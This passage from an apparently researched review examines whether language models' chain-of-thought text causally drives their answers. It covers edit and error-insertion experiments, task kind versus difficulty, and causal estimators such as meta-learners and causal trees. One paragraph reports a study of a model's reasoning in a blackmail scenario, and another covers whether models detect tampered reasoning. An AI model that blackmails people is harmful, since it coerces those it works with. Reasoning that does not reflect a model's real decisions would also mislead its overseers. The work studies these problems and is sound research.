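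A second experiment tested the content of these steps more directly by replacing one step with text of the same length from another question and leaving the rest of the reasoning unchanged. Replacing a supposed padding step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The difference is statistically significant but small, which again shows that one step rarely decides the answer. The exception was PrOntoQA, where replacing a supposed padding step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

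Large parts of the reasoning can matter even when single steps do not. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined reasoning on AIME 2025 problems and located the point in each piece where the text so far was enough to reproduce the final answer. The researchers then corrupted numbers either before or after that point and made the model answer immediately. At a corruption rate of 20%, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs when the corruption came after the point and in 61% when it came before. After the point, the model often appeared to recheck its answer, but these passages had little influence on it.

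### When an edit changes the answer

A changed answer shows that the model responds to the edited text, but this is not conclusive either. The text may be unlike anything the model would have written, and the model may be responding to that strangeness.

Garcia found an extreme case by accident when he replaced the line stating the answer with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." The replacement contains no mathematics, but Qwen 2.5-7B then put the wrong sign on 94 of 100 answers. Anyone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the deleted line was essential to the calculation.

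Paraphrasing can also change more than the wording. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, it lowered accuracy more consistently than any other edit, including the deliberately misleading ones. The rewritten text expressed doubt less often, in about 7% of sentences, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models also wrote 22% to 62% less. The earlier steps had kept their meaning, so accuracy probably fell because the models checked their work less. Paraphrasing did no harm in the 2023 experiment, perhaps because that model wrote only a few sentences and did little checking to begin with.

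Unnatural edits can also make reasoning look less important than it is. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into the blackmail reasoning that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and took others from different models or from the same model in another context. The insertions had almost no effect, and the model ignored or quickly overrode many of them. The researchers then let the model continue from the same point many times and chose a continuation that expressed the intended idea. Sentences obtained this way had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely.

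Models may also recognise the tampering and change their behaviour because they suspect a test, though the evidence so far is mostly reassuring. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the reasoning texts they gave to four large open models and asked the models which ones had been changed. Models warned about possible changes did only modestly better than the 50% chance rate, and models given no warning did no better than chance. When told that one step had been reworded or deleted, they identified the right place less than 10% of the time. They found an irrelevant inserted step 42.5% to 89.5% of the time, so crude insertions are the riskiest kind of edit. A model can still respond to odd text without reporting that someone has altered it, as the expressions of doubt show.

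One can also intervene inside the network instead of editing the text. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a tool that separates a network's internal numbers into features, and found the features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. Removing these lowered the probability of the answer far more than removing the same number of other features, and some of the important ones corresponded to ideas that did not appear in the written reasoning. But they tested only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning. Their method can show that the model uses some of the same features in both cases, but not why reasoning changes its answers to other questions.

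## Is it the kind of task or its difficulty for the model that matters?

Reasoning may help most with mathematics because calculations have intermediate results that a model can write down and reuse. Or it may help because most mathematics problems are too hard for the model to answer directly, in which case it would help just as much with equally hard questions about history. The difference matters for anyone who wants to predict which questions will benefit from reasoning. The kind of task is usually clear from the question, but difficulty depends on the model and would have to be reassessed for each new one.

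Ordinary benchmarks cannot settle this because they differ in both the kind of task and its difficulty for the model. In the 2024 comparison of 14 models on 20 data sets, reasoning raised the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, by 64 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MMLU. GSM8K consists of calculations, unlike most of MMLU, but it was also harder for the model, whose direct answers were right 24.9% of the time on GSM8K and 71.4% on MMLU. Either difference could explain the larger gain on GSM8K.

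Most studies relevant to this question measure how much a model's answer relies on the reasoning text rather than how the reasoning affects accuracy, so their findings may not apply to accuracy.

### Errors inserted into three benchmarks

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that difficulty matters most. They took questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. On GSM8K they changed a number or an arithmetic sign. On MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) they used five kinds of text error, such as a confident claim that a wrong option is right. If the final answer was then wrong, they counted the error as carried. The table combines their results on 21,238 continuations with the same model's scores in the 2024 comparison:

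| Benchmark | Errors carried | Accuracy in Jia and Mu's study | Accuracy with reasoning, 2024 comparison | Accuracy without reasoning, 2024 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 86.5% | 89.2% | 24.9% |
| MMLU | 22.3% | 74.8% | 73.8% | 71.4% |
| BBH | 40.9% | 57.9% | 58.7% | 50.8% |

Gemma carried more errors on the benchmarks where it was less accurate with reasoning, which is how Jia and Mu measured accuracy. The model answered 760 of 879 GSM8K questions correctly in several steps, which gives their figure of 86.5%. GSM8K is easy for Gemma only because the model writes out its steps. Without reasoning, GSM8K is the hardest of the three benchmarks and MMLU is the easiest, and by that ranking, the errors carried do not rise with difficulty.

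The selection of questions also affects the comparison between MMLU and BBH. The experiment included only questions that the model had answered correctly, which removed 14% of the questions on GSM8K and 42% on BBH. The remaining BBH questions probably include more that the model could only just answer, and almost any disturbance might turn such an answer wrong. To allow for this, an experimenter could make a harmless change at the same point and subtract the share of answers that it spoils. Jia and Mu did check whether the model used the inserted material. On BBH, 1.7% of the distinctive inserted tokens reappeared when the final answer was wrong, compared with 0.8% when the model ignored the error. The difference is in the expected direction but very small.

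The other problem is that the program scored some correct answers as wrong. Two people reread 500 of the continuations, including 35 from BBH that the program had scored as wrong, and found that 14 of those 35 were right. If the same share applies to all of BBH, the 40.9% falls to about 25%, close to the figure for MMLU. Jia and Mu acknowledge that the gap would shrink. They regard the differences between MMLU subjects as their cleanest evidence, because every MMLU question has four options and the errors were of the same five kinds.

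Within MMLU, the model carried 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology, where its accuracy was 93%, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where its accuracy was 36%. But the kind of task also changes with difficulty. The subjects with the highest shares of carried errors include college mathematics, abstract algebra, college computer science and formal logic, and those with the lowest are psychology, government, geography and biology. The main exception is "global facts", a recall subject in which the model carried 53.7% of errors, but that figure is based on only 54 continuations.

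Comparing subjects with similar accuracy roughly holds difficulty constant. In four subjects with accuracies between 67% and 70%, the model carried 25.0% of errors in anatomy, 27.0% in conceptual physics, 30.6% in high-school chemistry and 35.2% in high-school physics. The share rises with the amount of calculation in each subject, but this could be due to chance, since each subject had only a few hundred continuations, many of them from the same questions.

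### The type of error and the task

GSM8K differed from the other benchmarks in the type of error as well as in the task. To separate these, Jia and Mu added text errors on GSM8K, which asserted a wrong number, and numerical errors on multi-step arithmetic, a BBH task that they ranked as the hardest:

| | GSM8K | Multi-step arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical errors carried | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Text errors carried | 6.5% | 18.6% |

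The 61-point gap in the first row is between two arithmetic tasks. The size of the error does not explain the gap, because adding 1 to a number had about the same effect as doubling it. This is good evidence that reliance can vary greatly within one broad kind of task.

The gap between the same two tasks is only 12 points for text errors, so the result depends heavily on the type of error. The type of error also matters in other tasks. The model carried 41% to 52% of text errors in formal logic, abstract algebra and college mathematics, but only 7% to 19% of numerical errors in those three subjects and high-school mathematics.

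Jia and Mu also fitted a regression to all their data, in which difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation and the type of error for 0.8%. These figures do not show whether difficulty matters more than the *kind of task*, because the regression represents difficulty by a ranking of data sets, from GSM8K through MMLU and most of BBH to multi-step arithmetic. Any difference in kind between the data sets therefore counts as difficulty. The top rank also contains only numerical errors, so the 46-point gap between numerical and text errors on multi-step arithmetic counts as difficulty too.

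Two further models complicate the link with accuracy. The table gives the share of errors carried, with accuracy in brackets:

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama's results fit the difficulty explanation well. The second model, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, carried few errors even on benchmarks where it got most questions wrong, so training matters as well as difficulty. The accuracies are doubtful, because Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.4% on GSM8K with reasoning in the 2024 comparison, 30 points higher than in Jia and Mu's tests. Some of the apparent difficulty may therefore come from how they ran or scored the models.

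### Why do answers on GSM8K survive an error?

Mathematics gains the most from reasoning, yet answers on GSM8K nearly always survive an error in the reasoning. Jia and Mu attribute this to shortcuts that let the model reach the answer without using the altered text. If Gemma could take these shortcuts without writing any steps, it should also do well when it answers directly, but it got only 24.9% right that way. Even if all of those questions were among the 86.5% that entered the experiment, they would make up only 29% of the questions in it. Since 96% of the answers survived, at least about two-thirds of the experiment's questions must have had answers that survived even though the model could not normally answer them without steps.

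A better explanation is that the model works out the answer again in writing. The steps before the inserted error stay in place and the model adds more after it, so it still has written steps to use. If few inserted errors carry through to the final answer, that shows only that the model can do without one particular step, not without written steps altogether.

A model recovers from an error more often when the right number is still available. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, tested this on four sets of mathematics word problems, including GSM8K, and checked by hand that each error affected a number the answer needed. GPT-4 recovered most often when the altered number also appeared correctly in the question or an earlier step, less often when they altered the result of a calculation only where it first appeared, and least often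 when they altered that result everywhere.

Many errors in GSM8K solutions are probably of the easiest type. In Jia and Mu's example, a girl buys three apples and the altered step has her buy seven, so the model only has to look back at the question. Changed arithmetic signs, which made up 78% of the numerical errors on GSM8K, may be easier still, because the next step can use the correct result if it remains next to the wrong sign. The model carried 2.6% of the changed signs and 8.6% of the changed numbers. Across all three benchmarks, it carried 33.5% of errors a quarter of the way through the reasoning and 22.5% of those three-quarters of the way through. This also fits the account, since more correct results had already been written by the later point.

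Multi-step arithmetic may be different because a model often solves it by rewriting the whole expression in a shorter form on each line. Each step then needs only the latest line, so an error in that line carries into the next. The difference would then come from how the work is laid out, rather than from the task's difficulty or its kind in the usual sense. One could test this by having the model write GSM8K solutions in the same style.

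How obvious the error is can also matter. Yee and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when a number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. They also recovered more often when the preceding text contained random typing mistakes, which may have made an error seem more likely.

### When does the answer become predictable?

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, left the reasoning unaltered and examined how early one can predict a model's final answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, on a corrected version of MMLU and on GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning, they made three predictions. The first came from a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the final answer from the model's internal numbers. For the second, they cut the reasoning off and made the model answer.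 For the third, another language model read the reasoning so far and judged which answer, if any, it pointed to.

On MMLU, the probe could usually predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the reader both began near chance and improved together. The gap score, the average difference between the rates at which the two predictions improve, was 0.417 for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

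Boppana and colleagues suggest that MMLU mainly requires recall while GPQA requires several steps of reasoning. But GPQA is also much harder, so comparing the two benchmarks cannot show whether the kind of task or its difficulty is responsible. MMLU itself is mixed. The probe stayed at least 90% confident in its prediction throughout on 215 of 522 MMLU questions (41%), but its confidence was lower at some point on the rest.

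Some of the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond is also unnecessary. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 80% confident, and using the probe's answer, saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. On MMLU, even with a 95% threshold, this saved 68% of the tokens with the same loss of accuracy.

When models of different sizes answer the same MMLU questions, the results favour difficulty as the explanation. The probe's accuracy, averaged over the course of the reasoning, was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one and 88% for the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. The larger models probably know more of the answers before they start reasoning. However, the smaller models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so they differ from it in more than size. Probes may also work better on larger networks.

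An early prediction is closely related to the answer-change rate. If researchers force a direct answer before any reasoning and it usually matches the final one, reasoning rarely changes the answer. A prediction made later in the text is less closely related to that rate, because the reasoning up to that point may have settled the answer.

### The same questions in eight languages

Translating a question is another way to make it harder while keeping its content. In *The Reliance Hypothesis*, Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 1,347 MMLU questions in English and in professional translations into seven other languages. These range from Spanish, which has roughly an eighth as much training text as English, to Yoruba, which has very little. Four of the eight subjects mainly require knowledge, such as world religions and clinical knowledge, and the other four mainly require reasoning, such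 as formal logic and college mathematics. They hypothesize that a model relies more on its reasoning when it cannot recall the answer.

The researchers tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, another model replaced a word of the reasoning with its opposite, and they measured how far the probability of the original answer fell. The tested model could not write anything further, so it could not correct the mistake in later steps.

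On the knowledge subjects, the mistake affected 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. These figures count any answer whose probability fell by more than about 1% of its original value, and most of those answers did not change. In world religions, the share that changed was 2% in English and about 10% in Yoruba.

On the reasoning subjects, average reliance was about the same in every language. The mistake again affected more answers in languages with less text, but the increase was about half as steep as on the knowledge subjects, and it was offset by a smaller average fall among the affected answers. Comparing individual questions also shows a smaller difference between Yoruba and English on the reasoning subjects. There, the mistake changed 73 answers only in Yoruba and 40 only in English, compared with 80 and 9 on the knowledge subjects.

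This suggests that the kind of task and its difficulty for the model interact. A model that has stored a fact can answer correctly despite a mistake in its reasoning about it, but otherwise its answer depends mostly on that reasoning. For a calculation, the model usually has no stored answer in any language, so lack of knowledge matters less.

The evidence from Yoruba is thin, however. The models produced usable reasoning and an answer for 97% of the questions in English but only 35% in Yoruba, where accuracy was 31%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Resck and colleagues left out the combinations of model, subject and language with fewer than 30 usable replies, the difference between knowledge and reasoning subjects shrank to about a quarter of its size and was no longer significant. But in a test that replaced all of the reasoning with dots, the difference remained significant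 in 19 of 21 versions of the analysis.

### A trend between languages that vanishes within them

On the knowledge subjects, Resck and colleagues found that models relied more on their reasoning in languages where they were less confident, with a correlation of −0.97 between a language's average confidence and its average reliance. Within a single language, the correlation between the confidence of an answer and its reliance was on average −0.01. If models rely on their reasoning when they don't know the answer, one would expect a negative correlation there too.

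This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across groups disappears or reverses inside each group. An invented example with 100 answers in each of two languages shows how it can happen:

| | Confident answers that rely on the text | Unsure answers that rely on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Language A | 4 of 80 (5%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |
| Language B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both together | 10 of 100 (10%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

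Within each language, answers rely on the visible reasoning equally often whether the model is confident or unsure. When the languages are combined, unsure answers rely on it two and a half times as often as confident ones, but only because language B has more unsure answers and its answers rely on the reasoning more often.

Trusting written reasoning more when the model seems unsure would not help within one language, though the averages alone might suggest doing so. Comparisons of benchmarks and MMLU subjects could mislead in the same way. The model may carry more errors from its reasoning into its answers in college mathematics than in psychology, without carrying more on the harder questions within either subject. Only an analysis of individual questions can show whether difficulty matters within a benchmark or subject.

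Confidence varied little within some languages, which is one reason for caution. In English, the models gave 93% of their answers a probability above 99%, so there was little variation for reliance to correlate with. But in Yoruba the share was only 63%, and the pattern was general. Across 216 combinations of edit, measure and type of subject, the average size of the correlation was 0.47 between languages and 0.06 within them.

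### Scores that follow accuracy

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) raises the more basic objection that a measure of dependence on reasoning may be little more than a measure of accuracy. The paper examines a score that Lanham and colleagues had used, the percentage of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning (100% minus the answer-change rate). A high score is supposed to mean that the model does not depend on its reasoning.

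A weak model that always picks option A would score 100% without working anything out. To correct for such habits, Bentham and colleagues asked each question again without reasoning, with the options shuffled, and recorded how often the model picked the same letter. They divided the original score by this rate. Across three families of models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the normalised score rose with accuracy, and a straight line accounted for 74% of the variation (R² = 0.74). For the original score, R² was 0.025.

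The formula itself produces some of this correlation, because it can give different scores to two models whose answers never change with reasoning. A model that answers every four-option question correctly with or without reasoning has an original score of 100%. After shuffling, the right answer keeps its letter about 25% of the time, so the model's normalised score is 1/0.25 = 4. A model that always picks A also has an original score of 100%, but its answer is still A after shuffling, so its normalised score is 1.

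The objection still applies to simpler measures, because high accuracy leaves little room for answers to change. If a model is right 95% of the time in both conditions, at most 10% of its answers can differ. Reasoning may therefore change fewer answers on easy questions simply because models get those questions right. Resck and colleagues repeated their analysis on correct answers alone to address this. The difference between knowledge and reasoning subjects fell by about two-fifths but remained significant.

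### Crossing kind with difficulty

To separate kind from difficulty, an experimenter needs hard and easy questions of each kind. Suppose that, without reasoning, a model gets 60% of the easier questions and 20% of the harder ones right, both for calculation and for recall. The possible explanations then predict different gains from reasoning, shown here with invented figures in percentage points:

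| | Easier calculation | Harder calculation | Easier recall | Harder recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only kind matters | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Only difficulty matters | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Difficulty matters only for calculation | 10 | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The experimenter should measure difficulty by the model's accuracy *without* reasoning, in separate runs from those that measure the gain from reasoning. Accuracy with reasoning is unsuitable because it already includes the effect under study. GSM8K counts as hard for Gemma when difficulty is measured without reasoning, but would count as easy if it were measured with reasoning.

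Published scores allow a rough comparison of different kinds of task at similar difficulty. In the 2024 comparison of 14 models, Claude 3 Haiku answered between 47% and 57% of questions correctly without reasoning on each of five data sets. Reasoning added 15 points on BBH, 13 on FOLIO (a set of formal logic problems), 6 on murder mysteries and 1 on LSAT logical reasoning questions. It lowered accuracy by 5 points on stories about where people think objects are. So the kind of task seems to matter even when difficulty is similar. But some of these data sets have only a few hundred questions, and equal scores do not always mean equal difficulty. The murder mysteries have two suspects, so guessing would score 50%, compared with 20% on the LSAT questions. A proper experiment would use the same number of answer options in every data set.

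Difficulty within one kind of task is easiest to vary with generated problems. Bentham and colleagues generated 2,000 addition problems of each type, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of either two or three digits. They expected the model size at which reasoning changed the most answers to be larger for three-digit numbers than for two-digit ones. It was 13 billion parameters for both, but they compared only three sizes of Llama 2. An experimenter could vary the difficulty of recall tasks by using facts that appear more or less often in ordinary text, and of logic tasks by using arguments with more or fewer premises.

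Testing several models on the same questions is another way to vary difficulty. The same question can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one, with no change in the kind of task, wording or answer format, so comparing how much each model gains from reasoning helps isolate the effect of difficulty. The models should come from one family and have similar training, since reasoning training can change how a model handles errors.

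An experiment on whether a model relies on its visible reasoning needs further controls. It should use the same types of error in every kind of task, and the correct value should be equally easy to find elsewhere in the text. It should also include questions the model got wrong, so it must record whether the answer changes to the one the error implies, not just whether it becomes wrong. Each altered step also needs a harmless alteration for comparison.

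Two levels of difficulty are probably too few. Reasoning cannot improve accuracy much where the model is already right, and it may not help where the model would fail even with written steps, so the gain could be largest at intermediate difficulty. Reasoning might even lower accuracy on harder problems. Gong and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on the simpler theory-of-mind tests, ToMATO and ToMBench, and lowered accuracy only on HiToM, where cut-off replies may explain part of the drop. With four or five levels for each kind of task, an experimenter could see where the gain peaks and whether that point is the same for calculation and recall.

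## How can the questions on which reasoning matters be discovered from data?

An experiment that crosses question type with difficulty can test only the features the experimenter thought of in advance. Alternatively, researchers can record many features of each question and use a program to find those with which the effect of reasoning varies most. Statisticians developed such methods to find which patients respond best to a drug or which voters respond best to a leaflet. The main risk is that a search through enough features will find a pattern even in pure noise.

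Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, call causal methods "underrepresented in LLM development". A limited search found no published study that applies the estimators described here to the effect of a chain of thought. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) adapts the idea of an average treatment effect to measure how much single reasoning steps affect an answer, but not to find which questions benefit from reasoning. The worked examples below therefore use invented numbers.

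### Features that exist before the reasoning

Athey and Imbens (2015), in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*, require features that are "known not to be affected by the treatment". Many useful features of a question have a version that meets this rule and a tempting version that breaks it:

| Feature | Fixed before the model writes | Comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The benchmark's label | A label based on the model's reply |
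| Number of steps | Steps in a reference solution | Steps in the model's reasoning |
| Size of numbers | Largest number in the question | Largest number in the reply |
| Symbols | An equals sign in the question | An equals sign in the reply |
| Answer format | Multiple choice or open-ended | Whether the model kept to the format |
| Language | Language of the question | Language the model reasoned in |
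| Difficulty | Accuracy in separate runs without reasoning | Length of the reasoning |

Reasoning length is the most tempting of the late features to use, because providers report it for every reply. Like the equals signs in models' outputs, it can make reasoning look harmful on questions that are no different from the rest. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy from 50% to 70% on 100 equally hard questions of the same kind. On 60 of them the model finds a good method quickly, writes little and gets 90% right. On the other 40 it gets stuck, writes a lot and gets 40% right. Sorting the questions by length then shows a gain of 40 points over the 50% baseline on the first group and a loss of 10 on the second. A length predicted from the question alone would be a legitimate feature.

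Difficulty needs the most care. Measuring it with the same direct answers used to calculate the gain from reasoning produces regression to the mean. Ariel and colleagues avoided this by scoring a question's difficulty for one model by how often other models got it wrong. They also found that when they asked 29 models for only the answer, the models were more likely to write a long reply to harder questions. On two mathematics benchmarks, each 10-point rise in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long reply by 1.11, so a 60-point rise would multiply them by about 1.9. Many of those long replies contained reasoning, so the comparison condition includes more reasoning on hard questions, which makes the gain on them look too small.

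An experimenter can also include features that nobody has named by using a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025) represents questions with embeddings of 768 and 2,048 numbers. Embeddings can capture differences in topic or wording that a list of labels would miss. But someone has to read the questions in a group defined by, say, a high value of the 31st number to interpret it, and searching hundreds of extra features makes finding a false pattern more likely.

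### Regressing the paired difference

Most of the literature on varying treatment effects deals with a missing outcome, since each individual is observed either with the treatment or without it. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel et al., 2019) notes that if researchers could observe each individual's effect, they could estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) by regressing those effects on the features. A language model can answer the same question with and without reasoning, so researchers can regress the paired differences on the questions' features.

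The procedure is short: calculate the paired difference for each question, then fit any regression method that predicts it from the question's features. A simple regression might give, in percentage points,

gain = 2 + 8 × calculation + 1 × steps + 5 × calculation × steps,

where "calculation" is 1 for calculations and 0 for other questions. The predicted gain is 28 points for a three-step calculation and 5 points for a three-step history question. The last term shows how far the value of an extra step depends on the kind of task, which is the interaction that experiments on kind and difficulty look for.

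The differences are noisy. If reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 80%, a single pair of runs gives a difference of −1, 0 or +1, with a standard deviation of 63 percentage points. Averaging ten runs in each condition reduces the standard deviation to 20 points. This noise makes the regression less precise but does not bias it, as long as the features come from other runs.

Some routers, programs that decide which questions a model should think about, already use a similar method. Sin and colleagues describe one by Guo and colleagues (2026), which learns from how performance and token use differ with and without thinking, and turns thinking on when the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold. *DIRECT* (2026) makes a similar decision for robots, based on the instruction and the initial scene. On five robot tasks, thinking improved success on three and made no difference on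 two, while taking about 20 times as long.

Predicting whether reasoning will improve an answer is different from predicting whether the model will get the question wrong. A router that sends every difficult question to the thinking mode wastes money on many questions that the model gets wrong with or without reasoning.

### One condition per question

Sometimes each question has only one result, as when a company tests reasoning on live users who ask each question once, or when an agent takes actions that nobody can repeat. If each question was randomly assigned to run with or without reasoning, the comparison is still fair, but it is less precise than running every question both ways. Suppose accuracy is 50% without reasoning and 70% with it, and the difference between a question's two results has a standard deviation of 50 points. With 1,000 answers in total, the standard error of the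 average gain is 2.2 points if 500 questions are run both ways, and 3.0 points if 1,000 questions are run one way each.

Künzel and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the CATE from such data. They call them meta-learners because each can be built on any standard prediction method.

The T-learner fits two models. One predicts accuracy from the features of the questions that the language model reasoned about, and the other does the same for the questions it answered directly. The estimated gain for a new question is the first prediction minus the second. Because the two models make separate errors, the difference between them can look like a varying effect. In one of Künzel and colleagues' examples, the true effect was the same for everybody, but the treated group had only ten members. A straight line was the sensible fit for those ten, while the large untreated group supported a more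 detailed curve, so the estimated effect rose and fell.

The S-learner fits a single model to all the data, with the condition as one more feature. The estimated gain for a question is the difference between the model's predictions with that feature set to "reasoning" and to "no reasoning". Some prediction methods may ignore the condition if other features predict accuracy better, so the S-learner tends to push estimated gains towards zero. This makes the estimates more accurate if reasoning makes no difference on most questions, but less accurate if it does.

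The X-learner works in three stages. It suits data in which one condition is rare, such as a log with 10,000 direct answers and 500 answers with reasoning.

1. Fit two models of accuracy, as in the T-learner.
2. Fill in the missing result for each question. If the model reasoned and was right, and the first stage predicts 40% accuracy for direct answers to such a question, its estimated gain is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. If it was wrong, the estimate is −0.4. For questions answered directly, subtract the actual result from the predicted accuracy with reasoning.
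3. Regress these estimated gains on the features, separately for the two sets of questions, and take a weighted average of the two results. With so many direct answers, about 95% of the weight goes to the estimate from the 500 reasoned ones, because it relies on the well-estimated model of direct answering.

None of the S-, T- and X-learners was best in every simulation. Künzel and colleagues recommend the X-learner unless there is good reason to think that the effect is mostly zero. The choice matters less with plenty of data and few features. They reanalysed an experiment in which 38,218 American voters received a letter threatening to tell their neighbours whether they had voted, and 191,243 did not. With seven features per voter, the S- and T-learner estimates had a correlation of 0.99. The letter raised turnout by 8.1 percentage points on average, with the largest increase among people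 who had voted in three of the last five elections. It seems to have lowered turnout among a small number who had voted in only one. Earlier analysts had used simple linear models and found no such variation.

Reasoning often comes in more than two levels, such as low, medium and high effort. Acharki, Lugo and colleagues (2022) extend the meta-learners to this case in *Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects* and warn against merging several levels into one "treated" group. If hard questions tend to get high effort and easy ones low effort, merging the levels makes a difference in effort look like a difference between the questions.

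### Logs in which the system chose when to think

Data are harder to use when the system itself decided which questions to think about. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router that sends harder questions to a larger model, which then looks worse than the smaller one. The same can happen to thinking:

| | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% of 900 | 95% of 100 |
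| Hard questions | 30% of 100 | 50% of 900 |
| All questions | 84% of 1,000 | 54.5% of 1,000 |

Thinking raises accuracy by 5 points on easy questions and 20 points on hard ones, but when the two groups are pooled, it appears to lower accuracy by almost 30 points.

Comparing similar questions solves this only if the log records everything that influenced both the system's choice to reason and the chance of a right answer. Every kind of question must also have had some chance of being answered with reasoning and some chance of being answered without it. If the system reasoned about every question with an integral sign, the log contains no information about how it would have answered those questions directly.

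A doubly robust estimator combines a prediction of accuracy with an estimate of how often the system chose each condition. For a question with features x, the estimated result with thinking is

r(x) + (Y − r(x))/p(x) if the system thought, and r(x) if it did not,

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r(x) is the predicted accuracy with thinking and p(x) is the probability that the system would think. Suppose the prediction is 40%, the true accuracy is 60% and the system thinks about a quarter of such questions. A right answer then counts as 0.4 + 0.6/0.25 = 2.8, a wrong one as 0.4 − 0.4/0.25 = −1.2, and a question without thinking as 0.4. The average is 0.25 × (0.6 × 2.8 − 0.4 × 1.2) + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.6. The estimator recovers the true accuracy even though the prediction was wrong, because the probabilities were right. It also works if the prediction is right and the probabilities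 are wrong, but not if both are wrong.

Tsiourvas and colleagues tested such corrections on choosing between 13 language models, using about 44,000 questions that all the models had answered. They made artificial logs by keeping only one model's result for each question. When cost was ignored, a standard router trained on these logs scored 66.9. One trained on doubly robust estimates scored 83.5, close to the 86.0 of a router trained on all the results. But a simpler method, which predicted each model's result and picked the model with the highest prediction, scored 83.3 without weighting by the probability of selection, so the weighting seems to have added little. The artificial logs also slightly violated the first condition, since a model was more likely to be selected for a question it had answered well.

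With a language model, the company can usually rerun a random sample of logged questions both with and without visible reasoning, which is better than statistical correction. Where it can't, it can randomly assign a small share of new requests to one condition or the other, so that the probabilities are known and every kind of question has a chance of each condition.

### A causal tree, step by step

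A regression gives a formula, but people often want a short list of groups, such as "calculations with more than three steps". A causal tree produces one by repeatedly dividing the questions in two. At each step, the program tries every feature and scores each possible split by

[n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)²] × (τ₁ − τ₂)²,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions in the two groups and τ₁ and τ₂ are the estimated effects of reasoning in them. The second factor favours groups with very different effects, and the first favours groups of similar size. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy by 14 points on average across 400 questions, and the program considers three splits:

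| Split | Sizes | Gains in points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains numbers, or not | 200 and 200 | 24 and 4 | 100 |
| More than three steps, or fewer | 100 and 300 | 35 and 7 | 147 |
| In Welsh, or not | 20 and 380 | 50 and 12.1 | 68 |

The program splits on the number of steps. The Welsh questions show the biggest difference, but there are so few of them that separating them explains less of the variation. The program then repeats the search inside each group, and the final groups are called leaves. With paired data, the effect in a leaf is the average paired difference. With one condition per question, it is the accuracy of the reasoned answers minus that of the direct ones.

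Every split improves the fit to the data used to build the tree, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. Athey and Imbens subtract a penalty for the extra noise in smaller leaves. For paired differences and two equal halves, a split improves the penalised score only if the halves differ by more than about 1.4 standard errors, and chance alone produces a difference that large about 16% of the time. They therefore also use cross-validation, which builds the tree on part of the data, checks it on the rest and removes splits that fail the check. They also limit the number of cut-off points, because a feature such as question length offers hundreds of possible splits, any of which could look important by chance.

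The last step is honest estimation, in which the program uses some of the questions to choose the leaves and others to measure the effect in each leaf. Without this separation, questions whose results happen to be extreme tend to end up in the same leaf, and the leaf's average exaggerates the effect. In simulations by Athey and Imbens, 90% confidence intervals from causal trees contained the true effect 80% to 85% of the time when the same data were used for both tasks, and 89% to 90% of the time with honest estimation.

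The two halves have to contain different questions, not different runs of the same questions. Questions about the same passage, or translations of one question, belong in the same half, because otherwise chance results in the first half would partly recur in the second.

### One real feature and thirty-nine irrelevant ones

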